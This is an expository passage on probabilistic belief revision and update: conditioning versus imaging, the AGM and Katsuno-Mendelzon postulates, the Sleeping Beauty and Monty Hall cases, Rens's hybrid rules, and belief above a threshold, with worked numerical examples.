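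Suppose a friend with better eyesight tells Philippa that the book is on the table. The magazine must then be on the floor. Now suppose the friend says instead that she has just gone in and made sure the book is on the table. If the book was already there, she moved nothing, and the magazine is still on the floor. If the magazine was there, both are now on the table. The probability that the magazine is on the table should therefore stay at 0.5.

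| World | Prior | Conditioning on "the book is on the table" | Imaging on "the book is on the table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the table | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Book only | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Magazine only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning gives the right answer for the first message and imaging for the second. Imaging works here because the friend would move the book and leave the magazine alone, which happens to match Hamming distance. If the table had room for only one thing, she would have to take the magazine off. The probability of "magazine only" should then move to "book only", and imaging would agree with conditioning.

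Likewise, in the running example, if a neighbour has gone round to make sure that the lights are not both on, and would have switched one off at random if they were, the probability of the dark house should stay at 0.1, as it does under imaging with an equal split, instead of rising to 0.167.

### Worlds that include the time

Conditioning can also handle the friend's action if the worlds describe the room both before and after it. Suppose Philippa sees for herself that the book is on the table, and there is a probability c that somebody has put it there since the time her opinion was about, wherever it was before. If the book was on the table all along, she was bound to see it there. If the magazine was, she sees the book only if somebody moved it. The probability that the magazine is on the table as well is therefore

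0.5 × c / (0.5 + 0.5 × c) = c / (1 + c).

If nobody could have touched anything, c is 0 and the answer is 0, as in revision. If somebody certainly made sure of the book, c is 1 and the answer is 0.5, as in update. If c is 0.1, the answer is about 0.09, which neither rule gives when applied to the four worlds in the table.

This suggests that imaging is appropriate when the sentence would have become true whichever of the earlier worlds was actual, so that its truth is no evidence about which one was actual. In that case, the fractions in general imaging can be the probabilities that the change would turn one world into another.

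Friedman and Halpern argued in 1999 that the distinction between learning a fact and learning of a change partly reflects the choice of language, since one can describe a changing world as a static one by attaching times to the sentences. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* they add that Katsuno and Mendelzon's notion of update depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use. Still, an agent that lacks a probability for every possible change may find imaging easier to use, because it requires only a judgment about what a known action would do.

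### Correcting a belief about the past

One of those assumptions causes trouble when an observation is surprising. *Generalized Update* (Boutilier, 1995) takes its example from Robert Moore. Somebody dips litmus paper into a beaker that contains either an acid or a base. Litmus paper turns red in an acid and blue in a base.

Suppose a chemist is 90% sure that the liquid is an acid, and the paper turns blue. Dipping the paper is an action and its colour has changed, so this looks like a case for update. But the world most similar to one with an acid and unmarked paper, among those where the paper is blue, is a world with an acid and blue paper. Imaging by Hamming distance therefore leaves the probability of an acid at 0.9. If the paper shows the wrong colour 1% of the time, conditioning gives

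0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.083.

The test above explains the failure. The paper would probably not have turned blue in an acid, so the blue colour is evidence about what was in the beaker before anyone dipped the paper.

A different similarity relation would not really help. Moving the probability of "acid" to "base, with blue paper" gives the right answer about the liquid now, but it amounts to assuming that the acid turned into a base or that someone switched the contents. The chemist would still believe that a second beaker filled from the same bottle held an acid. Katsuno and Mendelzon's theory also cannot discard the acid world, because it updates every world the agent thinks possible, and one of its postulates guarantees a consistent result whenever the beliefs and the new sentence are each consistent.

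Boutilier's remedy is to compare whole explanations, each made up of a starting world, an event and an outcome. An explanation's rank is the sum of the ranks of disbelief of these three parts, which are whole numbers, as in Spohn's work. In his example, a warehouse agent believes a forecast of snow on a road and expects several trucks to be late, but then one arrives on time. Suppose "it did not snow" has rank 1, getting through snow on time has rank 2, and everything else has rank 0. Then "it snowed and the truck sped through" has rank 2, and "it did not snow" has rank 1. The agent accepts the lower-ranked explanation, that it did not snow, and now expects the other trucks to be on time too. Plain revision and plain update are both special cases of this method. In *On Stochastic Belief Revision and Update and their Combination*, Rens (2015) builds a hybrid of the two for probabilities.

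### What imaging is for

Rens and Meyer point out that Lewis never said whether imaging was a rule for revision or for update, and they call the question open. Katsuno and Mendelzon saw imaging as the probabilistic version of update. The book and magazine case supports their view, provided the agent knows what the change would do.

Causal decision theorists such as Joyce use imaging for subjunctive supposition instead. *The Ramsey Test Revisited* (Lindström and Rabinowicz 1994) discusses the standard example, the assassination of President Kennedy. Someone who learned that Lee Harvey Oswald did not kill Kennedy would conclude that somebody else did, but the same person can deny that somebody else would have killed Kennedy if Oswald had not.

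Suppose this person assigns probability 0.95 to "Oswald alone did it" and 0.05 to "only somebody else did it". Conditioning on Oswald's innocence makes it certain that somebody else was the killer. Imaging moves the 0.95 to a world where nobody killed Kennedy, and leaves "somebody else did it" at 0.05. Eva and colleagues describe the supposition behind this use of imaging as imagining that a local miracle or an ideal intervention had made the sentence true. This is close to update, except that nobody has to believe that any change took place.

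Gärdenfors instead called imaging a general revision method, because it gives a useful answer even when the new information contradicts what the agent believes. Following this view, Kinh Chhogyal and three co-authors constructed three revision strategies from imaging in 2014. But a rule isn't trustworthy just because it gives an answer. When Ruth and Tom saw the kitchen light on after a neighbour had told them it was off, imaging gave them both the same answer. That answer is right if somebody has just switched the light on, but not if the neighbour was wrong.

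Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, doubts that the usual postulates for either update or revision describe learning at all. Whether the world is static or changing is only an interpretation placed on the postulates and is not part of them. He shows that both sets can be read as describing which conditionals an agent already believes. On this reading, the postulate that the agent must accept the new sentence A requires only the belief that if A were true, A would be true, rather than blind trust in a source.

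### Belief above a threshold

Many people say that conditioning corresponds to revision and imaging to update. Eva and colleagues test whether this is exactly true. Their agent has a probability distribution and believes a sentence outright if its probability is at least a fixed threshold t, which is above 1/2 and at most 1. On supposing S, the agent accepts the sentences whose probability is at least t after conditioning or imaging on S. Eva and colleagues check whether these changes in outright belief obey the AGM postulates for revision or Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates for update.

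Two postulates are decisive. Preservation, one of the AGM postulates, requires an agent to keep all its beliefs when the new sentence is consistent with them. Compositionality, from Katsuno and Mendelzon, requires the agent to separately change each world it thinks possible, then believe whatever is true in all the resulting worlds. This requirement closely resembles the way imaging preserves mixtures.

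Conditioning is sure to satisfy all the AGM postulates if two conditions hold. The agent's beliefs, before and after, must be consistent and closed under logical consequence, and t must be no higher than (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. (It also satisfies them all if t is 1, so that belief means certainty.)

The number comes from Preservation. Suppose the agent believes X, and S is consistent with its beliefs. It then cannot believe "not both S and X", because together with X this would imply "not S". So B(S and X) is above 1 − t. If the agent already believes S, it also believes "S and X", and B(X | S) is at least t. If it does not, B(S) is below t, and

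B(X | S) = B(S and X) / B(S) > (1 − t) / t.

This is enough to keep the belief in X if (1 − t) / t is at least t, which is true exactly when t is at most 0.618.

With a higher threshold, such as 0.8, the agent can lose a belief on learning something compatible with it. Let worlds 11, 10 and 01 have probabilities of 0.25, 0.6 and 0.15. The agent believes that the kitchen light is on, with probability 0.85, and has no firm opinion about the hall light. When it learns that the hall light is on, its probability for the kitchen light falls to 0.625, which is below the threshold, so it no longer believes that the kitchen light is on.

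The conditions are very restrictive. If an agent's beliefs leave a world open, that world must have a probability above 1 − t, or the agent would believe that it is not the actual one. With t at 0.618 or lower, each open world must have a probability above 0.38, so there can be at most two. Philippa, who has two equally likely worlds, just meets the conditions. The agent in the running example does not, because with a threshold of 0.6 it believes that the kitchen light is on and that the hall light is on, but not that both are.

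Eva and colleagues use Lewis's original imaging rule, with a single nearest world. This rule always satisfies five of the nine update postulates. It satisfies all nine, for any threshold above 1/2, if the agent's beliefs remain consistent and closed when the language also contains Stalnaker's conditionals, "if X were true, Y would be true". This stronger condition on the beliefs replaces the limit on the threshold.

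The opposite pairings fail even under these conditions. Conditioning can violate Compositionality at any threshold below 1, and imaging can violate Preservation at any threshold. In Philippa's case, imaging violates Preservation. She was certain that exactly one thing was on the table, and "the book is on the table" is consistent with that, but after imaging on this sentence she gives only 0.5 probability to there being exactly one thing on the table. The theorems show that the old analogy holds for highly idealized agents, but they don't determine whether a given piece of news calls for revision or update.

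### Sleeping Beauty

That judgement is the weak point in one application of imaging to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, again on Tuesday, after a drug has erased her memory of Monday. When she wakes, she cannot tell which day it is. On Monday, they then tell her that it is Monday. The puzzle is how strongly she should believe that the coin landed heads, both before and after they tell her this.

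There are three possibilities when she wakes: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, and tails and Tuesday. These are worlds in a slightly extended sense, since they also specify what day it is now. David Lewis thought that she should begin with 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for each of the others, because she has learned nothing relevant to the coin. Adam Elga thought that each should get 1/3. Both conditioned on "it is Monday", which raises the probability of heads to 2/3 for Lewis and 1/2 for Elga.

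Cozic, in *Imaging and Sleeping Beauty*, proposes imaging instead. When Beauty learns that it is Monday, imaging moves the probability of "tails and Tuesday" to the most similar Monday world, "tails and Monday", so the probability of heads stays at Lewis's 1/2. Beauty can then agree with Lewis about the probability of heads when she wakes and with Elga about its probability once she knows that it is Monday. To justify the rule, Cozic cites a result by Bernard Walliser and Denis Zwirn, who derived rules like conditioning from a probabilistic version of the AGM postulates and rules like imaging from a probabilistic version of the update postulates.

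Cozic concedes that his argument fails unless "it is Monday" reports a change, and that the message seems only to narrow down what Beauty already knew when she woke. He replies with an example about a fruit basket. An agent gives a probability of 1/4 to each of four possible contents: an apple and a banana, an apple and a coconut, an apple alone, and a banana and a coconut. Somebody then removes any banana and any coconut. The agent hears first that there is no longer a banana, and later that there is no longer a coconut. Imaging on both messages leaves the probability of an apple at 3/4, where it began. Imaging on the first and conditioning on the second makes the agent certain that there is an apple, which is absurd. So imaging can be the right response to a second message even when that message only adds detail to the first.

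That much seems right, but the comparison with Beauty fails. "There is no longer a coconut" would have been true whatever was in the basket, because somebody took out any coconut there was, whereas "It is Monday" would have been false on Tuesday. Nothing turned a Tuesday into a Monday, so the message is evidence against Tuesday, and imaging does not take that evidence into account. Cozic's argument therefore does not establish that imaging is the right rule for beliefs about what day it is, though conditioning may not be the right rule either.

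### What people do

Baratgin and Politzer (2010), in *Updating*, suspect that people often treat a fact as news of a change. In the Monty Hall puzzle, most people say the probability that the car is behind the door they chose is 1/2, although the right answer is 1/3. On this account, they respond to the open door as if the game had changed from three doors to two. Baratgin, in *Updating our beliefs about inconsistency*, argues that the heuristics other psychologists had proposed to explain this answer can be restated as the same kind of update.

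Baratgin and Politzer designed four experiments using three hollow tubes, one with a ball inside, in place of doors. The participant chose a tube and estimated the probability that it held the ball. The experimenter said he would open an empty tube from the other two, did so, and asked for a new estimate. In the first experiment he gave a message with no new information, to see whether people would change their estimates simply because they expected a message to matter. Baratgin had already found such an effect in 2007 with a similar puzzle about three prisoners. The second experiment examined how participants understood the situation. The last two made explicit the structure of the puzzle and the fact that the message only narrowed down a fixed set of possibilities. The most common answer was then 1/3.

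This is good evidence that the puzzle's wording contributes to the usual mistake, but much weaker evidence that people revise by imaging. Imaging on "the car is not behind door 3", with door 3's probability split equally between the other two doors, gives each of them 1/2, but so does conditioning on the same sentence. If people thought that the host would have moved a car from door 3 to door 2, imaging would even give the correct 1/3 for door 1.

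Baratgin and Politzer's introductory example has the same limitation. A host picks a fruit at random from two bananas, two apples and a pear. The probability of the pear rises from 1/5 to 1/3 whether she says that her choice is not a banana or that someone removed the bananas before she chose. The two rules can give different results only if the initial probabilities are unequal. If the three doors had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, ruling out the third would raise the first door's probability to 0.625 by conditioning and to 0.6 by imaging with an equal split.

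Other experiments compare learning a sentence with supposing it. If people follow the Bayesian norm, the probability they give A on the supposition that B is true should equal the one they give A after learning B. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating: Learning versus supposing*, compared the two probabilities in three experiments and found substantial differences. Supposing B seemed to change people's opinion about A less than learning B did.

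Bonanno cites this result and gives an example that might help explain it. He believes that his colleague Louis dreads company and stayed away from last night's party. When he supposes that Louis went, he thinks Louis was anxious and left early. If he learned that Louis had gone, he would look for an explanation and might decide that he had been wrong about Louis. People may examine the consequences of a supposition without asking how it could have become true. Or they may simply give a supposition less weight than a fact. The difference alone does not show which explanation is right.

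Neither group of findings can establish a norm. A contestant who switches doors wins two times in three, even if many people think switching makes no difference, and misjudging B(A | B) need not give an agent a reason to believe something else after learning B. But such findings can show that an experimenter has applied the norm to the wrong question. *Is the mind Bayesian?* (Baratgin and Politzer, 2006) sets out conditions that a study should meet before it uses the Bayesian model as a standard for human judgement. Someone who answers 1/2 after taking the open door for a change in the game may have reasoned consistently but misunderstood the host. If supposing and learning have different effects, researchers who ask people for conditional probabilities cannot assume that the answers match what those people would believe after learning that the condition is true.

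## Rules that mix conditioning with similarity

Conditioning preserves the probability ratios among the worlds that fit the evidence, but it is undefined when the evidence had probability zero. Similarity rules are always defined, but they change those ratios even when there is no reason to. An obvious compromise is to condition when the evidence had positive probability and use a similarity rule otherwise.

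Mishra and Nayak describe one such compromise as the traditional practice, in which the agent conditions on information that is consistent with its beliefs and images on information that isn't. In 2018, Rens and colleagues proposed two rules that combine conditioning with their Shepard-based rule, one that switches between the two methods and one that blends them. The Shepard-based rule gives each surviving world some probability from every world, and more from worlds that resemble it. Rens had earlier designed a different mixture for agents who can't tell whether they are learning a fact or learning that the world has changed.

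### Switching at zero

The switching rule conditions on A if B(A) is greater than zero, and otherwise uses the Shepard-based rule. In the running example, "the lights are not both on" had a probability of 0.6, so the switching rule conditions on it. The distances between worlds affect the result only when A is false in every world the agent thought possible.

This happened to Ruth, who saw the kitchen light on after her neighbour had convinced her that it was off. Her probabilities were then 0.667 for world 01 and 0.333 for world 00. The switch gives 0.577 to 11 and 0.423 to 10, which is close only by coincidence to the 0.571 and 0.429 she would get by returning to her original opinions. Tom had the same probabilities as Ruth after the report, so the switch gives him the same answer, although returning to his original opinions would give him 0.143 and 0.857.

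When B(A) is zero, the penalty in the Shepard-based function applies equally to every pair of worlds that matters, so it cancels. The new probability of each A-world w is then proportional to

s(w) = Σ<sub>w′</sub> B(w′) × e<sup>−d(w, w′)</sup>.

This number doesn't depend on A. The agent could calculate it in advance for every world it has ruled out, rescale the results into a fallback distribution, and condition that distribution on whatever surprising sentence it learns. The switch is therefore an ordered list of two distributions, and the distances determine the second. The user doesn't have to write the second distribution by hand, but it contains nothing about what the agent believed before it held its current one.

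With the switch, a tiny change in the prior can also change the posterior abruptly. Quinton was certain that his friend Keaton had a quail and a raven, and then heard that Keaton had no quails. The Shepard-based rule gave probability 0.135 to "only a swallow" and 0.73 to Keaton having a raven. Suppose Quinton had instead started with a probability of one in a million for "only a swallow" and zero for the other worlds without a quail. The evidence would then have positive probability, so he would condition on it and become certain that Keaton has only a swallow, and his probability for a raven would be zero.

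Any rule that conditions whenever it can will have this jump, whatever its fallback. If he had given the one-in-a-million probability to "a raven and a swallow" instead, conditioning would have made him certain of that. As the tiny probability shrinks to zero, the two priors approach the same distribution, but their posteriors stay completely different, so the fallback's posterior at zero can't match both.

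*Simplicial Semantics for Belief Revision* (2026) raises a related question about agents without probabilities. If an agent thinks only a few worlds are possible, learning one fact may leave just one of them, and the agent can then infer several other facts. On the Bayesian view, the agent should accept these inferences and look to nearby worlds only when every world it thought possible has been ruled out. The paper's approach is also meant to allow cases where the agent looks to nearby worlds while some of the original ones remain possible. Quinton's one-in-a-million world might be such a case.

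### Blending by the probability of the evidence

Rens and colleagues call switching "arguably a harsh approach" and propose a gradual alternative. For each A-world w, let S(w) be the total that the Shepard-based rule collects before rescaling. The blend gives w the probability

B′(w) = (1/γ) × [B(A) × B(w) + (1 − B(A)) × S(w)],

where γ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If B(A) is 1, this is conditioning, and if B(A) is 0, it is the Shepard-based rule.

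In the running example, S is 0.384 for world 10, so the value for that world is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.384 = 0.334. The values for worlds 01 and 00 are 0.239 and 0.177. Dividing each value by the total, 0.749, gives the last column.

| World | Prior | Conditioning and the switch | Shepard-based rule | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (both on) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 (kitchen only) | 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.395 | 0.445 |
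| 01 (hall only) | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.306 | 0.319 |
| 00 (both off) | 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.300 | 0.236 |

The blend removes the jump. If Quinton gives "only a swallow" a prior of one in a million, its new probability is almost the same as if he had given it zero. A prior of 0.01 leads to a new probability of 0.278, and a prior of 0.5 to 0.690. The blend also corrects two faults of the Shepard-based rule. Hearing a tautology no longer changes the probabilities, and neither does hearing the same evidence a second time, because in both cases B(A) is already 1.

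But the blend disturbs the agent's beliefs when the evidence is ordinary. Quinton had a prior of 0.5 on "only a swallow" and was certain that if Keaton had no quail, he had only a swallow. After learning that Keaton had no quail, Quinton gave 0.31 to worlds he had ruled out. Likewise, if the agent in the running example learns "the lights are not both on" and then "the kitchen light is on", the blend gives 0.18 to both lights being on, which the agent had just learned was false.

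A bookmaker can also exploit an agent who announces the blend. The gap between the blend's 0.236 and the conditional probability of 0.167 for a dark house guarantees the agent a loss of €1.24 on €30 tickets, slightly more than in the imaging example. The switch avoids this loss because it conditions on any evidence with positive probability.

Rens and colleagues reason that if an agent should condition when A is completely consistent with its beliefs, it should condition to the degree that A is consistent with them. They take B(A) to be that degree. But B(A) measures how strongly the agent expected A, not how consistent A is with its beliefs. Sentences with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.001 both don't conflict with the agent's beliefs at all.

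Suppose someone tosses a fair coin ten times, and an agent is 90% sure that the hall light is on, whatever the coin does. The agent then learns the exact sequence of heads and tails. Every sequence had a probability of 1/1,024, so the blend relies almost entirely on the Shepard-based rule, and the probability that the light is on falls to 68.5%. It falls by the same amount for every sequence, so the agent knows beforehand that it will become less confident about the light for no reason. This violates Huttegger's averaging condition.

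The low probability of the evidence is, by itself, a poor sign that an agent's prior was wrong. Every sequence of twenty fair coin tosses is very improbable, and one of them has to occur. Twenty heads in a row should make an agent doubt a prior that treats the coin as fair, because a coin biased towards heads would make that result much more likely. But an agent who suspects bias can include it in the prior and condition on the tosses.

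Conditioning's share of the mixture also differs from B(A), because the rule mixes the weights before rescaling them. In the running example, B(A) is 0.6, but conditioning contributes 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the total of 0.749, a share of 48%. The share shrinks as the language grows, because the Shepard-based rule collects probability for every surviving world. If the agent learns only that the first of the ten tosses landed heads, B(A) is 0.5, but conditioning's share is about 4%, and the probability for the hall light still falls from 0.9 to 0.694. Averaging the two finished posteriors would at least make the shares equal to B(A) and 1 − B(A).

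The blend also depends on the choice of vocabulary. If the basic sentences are "kitchen on" and "same state", it gives the dark house a probability of 0.203 instead of 0.236.

### Six postulates

Rens and colleagues compare the two rules using six postulates. The first five come from Gärdenfors, and the sixth is new. Let B\*<sub>A</sub> be the belief state after revision by a consistent sentence A.

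1. B\*<sub>A</sub> is a belief state.
2. B\*<sub>A</sub>(A) = 1.
3. If A and C are logically equivalent, B\*<sub>A</sub> = B\*<sub>C</sub>.
4. If B(A) > 0, B\*<sub>A</sub> is the result of conditioning B on A.
5. If B\*<sub>A</sub>(C) > 0, B\*<sub>A and C</sub> is the result of conditioning B\*<sub>A</sub> on C.
6. If B(A) > 0 and C entails A, B\*<sub>A</sub>(C) = B(C).

They report that the switch satisfies all six postulates and the blend only the first three. The results for the first five are correct, but the sixth contradicts the second. Every sentence entails itself, so C can be A. The sixth then requires A to keep its old probability, while the second requires that probability to become 1. Both can hold only if B(A) was already 1. In the running example, the probability of "the lights are not both on" would have to stay at 0.6 and also rise to 1.

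So no rule satisfies all six postulates, and the result about the switch cannot be correct as the manuscript prints it. The manuscript's claim that conditioning leaves the probability of every such C unchanged is also wrong. Conditioning on "not both on" raises the probability of "only the kitchen light is on", which entails "not both on", from 0.3 to 0.5. The wording may differ in the version that Rens and colleagues published in a conference volume in 2018, but no version can keep both requirements.

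The mistake seems to come from their reason for the postulate, that learning A gives the agent no new information about a sentence that entails A. But A is evidence for any such sentence, provided that neither had probability 0 or 1. If C entails A, C could have been false because A was false, and learning A rules out that possibility. Conditioning on A therefore divides the probability of C by B(A).

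What conditioning preserves is the ratio between any two sentences that entail A. Equivalently, as Yablo writes, it preserves probabilities conditional on the evidence. One could repair the sixth postulate by requiring this instead:

B\*<sub>A</sub>(C) = B(C | A) if B(A) > 0 and C entails A.

The switch satisfies the repaired version, but the blend does not. However, the repaired version adds nothing to the list of postulates, because the fourth already requires conditioning.

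A weaker repair, which may be closer to the original idea, would require only that the weights be retentive in the sense that Rens and Meyer (2017) define in *Imagining Probabilistic Belief Change as Imaging (Technical Report)*, so that no probability moves from one A-world to another. The blend would still fail this requirement. One could also restrict the printed postulate to cases where B(A) is 1. It would then require only that learning A change nothing when A is already certain, and the blend would also satisfy it.

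Rens and colleagues suspect that the last three postulates are too strong, and suggest weakening them just enough to allow the blend. The sixth certainly needs changing. But weakening the fourth would let ordinary evidence change the odds between two worlds that both fit it, and the intuitive appeal of a gradual rule is a weak reason to allow this.

### Choosing the fallback

The fourth postulate places no restriction on evidence of probability zero, so the fifth must constrain that case. It requires that learning A and then C, when C is still possible, give the same result as learning both at once. The switch satisfies this because the numbers s(w) don't depend on the evidence. Learning "A and C" selects a smaller set of worlds than learning A, but the ratios among the probabilities of those worlds are the same.

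Switching to imaging can violate the postulate, as Rens showed for an earlier rule of this kind. Suppose Quinton images on "Keaton has no quails" and ends up giving 0.5 to "a raven and a swallow" and 0.5 to "only a raven". If he then learns that Keaton doesn't have only a raven, he conditions and becomes certain of a raven and a swallow. But if he learns both facts at once, the world with a quail and a raven has two nearest worlds where both facts hold, "a raven and a swallow" and "no birds". He ends up giving 0.75 to the first and 0.25 to the second.

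This is an advantage of the Shepard-based fallback, but the fallback also leaves Quinton unsure about the raven. Rens and Meyer's technical report describes an approach that could avoid both problems. The agent first uses a rule for revising belief sets to decide which worlds it now thinks possible, then uses distance-based weights to divide the probability among only those worlds.

If the first step keeps the surviving worlds closest to any world Quinton had thought possible, only the two with a raven remain. Each gets probability 0.5, and he stays certain about the raven. As long as the first step obeys the AGM postulates and the weights don't depend on the evidence, this fallback satisfies the fifth postulate too. The fallback amounts to an ordered list with an entry for each distance from the agent's old beliefs. The user still has to supply a distance, and Ruth and Tom still get the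 same answer.

### Mixing revision with update

Rens's hybrid combines two complete answers, one for learning a fact and one for learning that the world has changed. It requires a model of how the world changes and of what the agent would observe. For each world w′ and event e, the model gives the probability p(e | w′) that e occurs in w′ and the probability p(w | w′, e) that e turns w′ into w. It also gives the probability o(A | w) of observing A when w is the world after the change.

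The update half uses these numbers to predict where the world has gone, then weights each possible destination by how likely the observation would be there:

B<sup>update</sup>(w) = (1/γ) × o(A | w) × Σ<sub>w′</sub> Σ<sub>e</sub> B(w′) × p(e | w′) × p(w | w′, e).

The revision half is itself a switch. It conditions if B(A) is positive, and otherwise images on A and weights the result by o(A | w). A trade-off factor t(A, w), between 0 and 1, combines the two halves:

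B′(w) = (1/γ) × [(1 − t(A, w)) × B<sup>revision</sup>(w) + t(A, w) × B<sup>update</sup>(w)].

Rens calls this factor ontic strength. It is 1 if the information certainly results from a physical event and 0 if it is purely informative. He gives the example of taking off dark glasses after an hour and finding the day less bright than expected. The weather may have changed or the eyes may have adapted, so a value of one half would be reasonable.

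His worked example adapts a story from Boutilier. An agent is certain that a book and the grass are dry, and assigns probability 0.67 to the book being on the patio and 0.33 to its being in the house. It then learns that the grass is wet. Rain or a sprinkler could have caused this, and either would probably affect a book on the patio differently from one indoors.

| Strength | Inside, dry | Outside, dry | Inside, wet | Outside, wet |
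|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (revision only) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 1 (update only) | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.51 |

The columns describe the book, and the grass is wet in all of them. (In the last row, the missing 0.01 belongs to worlds with dry grass.) Revision changes the agent's beliefs about the grass but not about the book, because imaging by Hamming distance changes as little as possible. Update takes into account what wets grass, so the agent becomes 59% sure that the book is wet. Rens says his probabilities are debatable and only illustrative.

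In a second case, the agent learns that the grass is wet and the book is dry. With a strength of 1, it ends up only 68% sure of this, according to Rens's table (his discussion gives 78%). The hybrid therefore violates success, because its observation model allows the agent to observe a sentence in worlds where that sentence is false. This is reasonable for a noisy sensor, but Rens's numbers break his own requirement that the probabilities of all possible observations add up to 1 in each world. In one world, he gives 0.95 to "the grass is wet" and 0.8 to "the grass is wet and the book is dry".

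He tests the hybrid against three postulates, which correspond to the first three listed above. Only the postulate about equivalent sentences holds in general. The result can also be undefined, for example if the model assigns probability zero to the observation in every world the agent could have reached.

Rens states a theorem that the other two postulates hold under extra conditions. The agent must be able to observe A in every A-world and nowhere else, and must never observe a contradiction. There must also be an event that could happen in any world and whose possible outcomes, taken together, are exactly the A-worlds. Under these strict conditions, the theorem holds if the strength is the same in every world, but it can fail if the strength varies. Suppose revision makes the agent certain of world 10 and update makes it certain of world 11. If the strength is 1 in world 10 and 0 in world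 11, the formula gives both worlds zero, leaving no probability to rescale.

### Setting the trade-off factor

Reading the strength as the probability that the news reports a change can give the wrong answer, as the case of Philippa's book and magazine shows. With a 0.1 chance that somebody had made sure the book was on the table, conditioning on the whole history gave a probability of 0.09 that the magazine was there too. Revision gives 0 and update gives 0.5, so mixing them with a strength of 0.1 gives only 0.05.

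The correct strength is 0.18. If somebody interfered, the book was certain to be on the table, whereas otherwise the chance was one half. Learning that it is there raises the probability of interference from 0.1 to 0.18. If Philippa had initially been 90% sure that the book was on the table, the correct strength would have been 0.11. The correct strength depends on the agent's beliefs at the time, so a designer cannot fix it in advance for each observation and world. An agent able to calculate it could condition on the whole history and would not need the hybrid rule.

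Rens admits that a designer will find it hard to set the strengths. He also leaves open whether the agent should work them out or receive them with the information. The rest of the model needs many numbers too. With eight worlds and three events, the transitions alone require 168 independent ones. Rens's example specifies transitions only from the two worlds the agent first thinks possible, which is enough for one step but not for the next.

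In *A Stochastic Belief Change Framework with an Observation Stream*, Rens later added another factor, for how far an observation results from the agent's own action instead of an outside event. In his example, elves drive orcs out of a forest and then see no orcs there. He sets the factor at 0.75 in the dark and 0.5 in daylight, and writes that he is "not entirely comfortable" with this part of the model. Because the factor varies between worlds, the new probabilities also need rescaling. The formula omits this step, so the elves' probabilities add up to about 0.98 instead of 1. The observation model is better than the earlier one, though. It adds up the probabilities for complete descriptions of the world to get the probability of observing a sentence, so "the grass is wet" can no longer be less likely than "the grass is wet and the book is dry".

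## Accepting a sentence without becoming certain of it

A rule that satisfies the success requirement makes the agent certain of whatever it learns, but people often accept things without being certain of them. Delgrande's *Revising Beliefs on the Basis of Evidence* gives the example of drivers who believe their car is where they parked it but would admit, if pressed, that somebody might have stolen or towed it.

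An agent like this has outright beliefs as well as probabilities, and a theory of revision should explain how the two change together. Leitgeb (2012), in *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability*, explains that belief can't be probability 1, because people believe things they are not certain of. It also doesn't seem to be probability above a fixed threshold, because someone who believes two sentences should be able to believe that both are true, even if the probability of both falls below the threshold.

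### The AGM postulates

The best-known standard for changes in outright belief is the set of AGM postulates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alchourrón and Makinson had been studying changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors had been studying belief change and conditionals, before the three wrote their 1985 paper. The postulates concern an agent that revises its belief set by a sentence A:

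1. Closure: the new beliefs include all their logical consequences.
2. Success: the agent believes A.
3. Inclusion: the agent believes nothing that doesn't follow from its old beliefs together with A.
4. Preservation: if A is consistent with the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all and adds A.
5. Consistency: the new beliefs are consistent, unless A is a contradiction.
6. Extensionality: logically equivalent sentences lead to the same new beliefs.
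7. Superexpansion: revising by "A and C" produces no belief that doesn't follow from C together with the result of revising by A.
8. Subexpansion: if C is consistent with the result of revising by A, then everything that follows from the two together is believed after revising by "A and C".

If A contradicts the old beliefs, Inclusion and Preservation don't constrain the revision, and the agent has to choose which beliefs to give up. Katsuno and Mendelzon proved in 1991 that the methods satisfying all eight postulates are exactly those that rank worlds by plausibility. The worlds the agent's beliefs leave open come first in the ranking. After learning A, the agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible A-worlds.

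Suppose an agent believes exactly the sentences with probability 1. When it conditions on news compatible with its beliefs, it rules out the worlds where the news is false and leaves the others open, as the postulates require. But no later conditioning can bring back the worlds it has ruled out, which is why Ruth could not correct her belief that the kitchen light was off. Delgrande treats conditioning as the case where reports are perfectly reliable. In that case, a report of A followed by a report of "not A" leaves the agent in an absurd state where it believes everything, which violates Consistency.

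Ordered lists of distributions solve this problem, but the user has to supply them. Another solution is to let the agent believe a sentence whose probability is below 1, so that believing it never permanently rules out a world.

### Belief above a threshold

Eva, Shear and Fitelson tested the threshold view, which philosophers call the Lockean thesis. On this view, an agent believes a sentence if and only if the agent gives it a probability of at least t. The agent's beliefs can then be inconsistent. With a threshold of 0.6, the agent in the running example believes that each light is on and that they are not both on. Raising the threshold does not solve the problem in general. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and a threshold of 0.999, the agent believes of each ticket that it will lose, but believes that one of them will win.

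Suppose every world has positive probability. Flaminio and colleagues prove that threshold beliefs are then closed under logical consequence only if the agent has a strongest belief, from which all the others follow, and each world where that belief is true is more probable than all the worlds where it is false combined. If the strongest belief is true in n worlds, its probability must therefore be above n/(n + 1).

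The running example meets this condition if the threshold is 0.9. The strongest belief is then "at least one light is on". The three worlds where it is true have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the world where no light is on has a probability of 0.1.

To revise by A, Flaminio and colleagues use Jeffrey's rule to raise the probability of A exactly to the threshold, or change nothing if it has already reached the threshold. This method always satisfies Success, Inclusion and Extensionality, but it can violate Closure, Preservation and Consistency. In the running example, raising the probability of "the lights are not both on" to 0.9 lowers the probability that at least one light is on from 0.9 to 0.85. The agent therefore stops believing that at least one light is on, even though that belief was compatible with the new sentence.

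### Stable sets

Leitgeb keeps beliefs closed under logical consequence by letting the threshold depend on the distribution. Let r be a number that is at least 1/2 and less than 1. A set of worlds X is stable if

B(X | Y) > r for every set Y that overlaps X and has positive probability.

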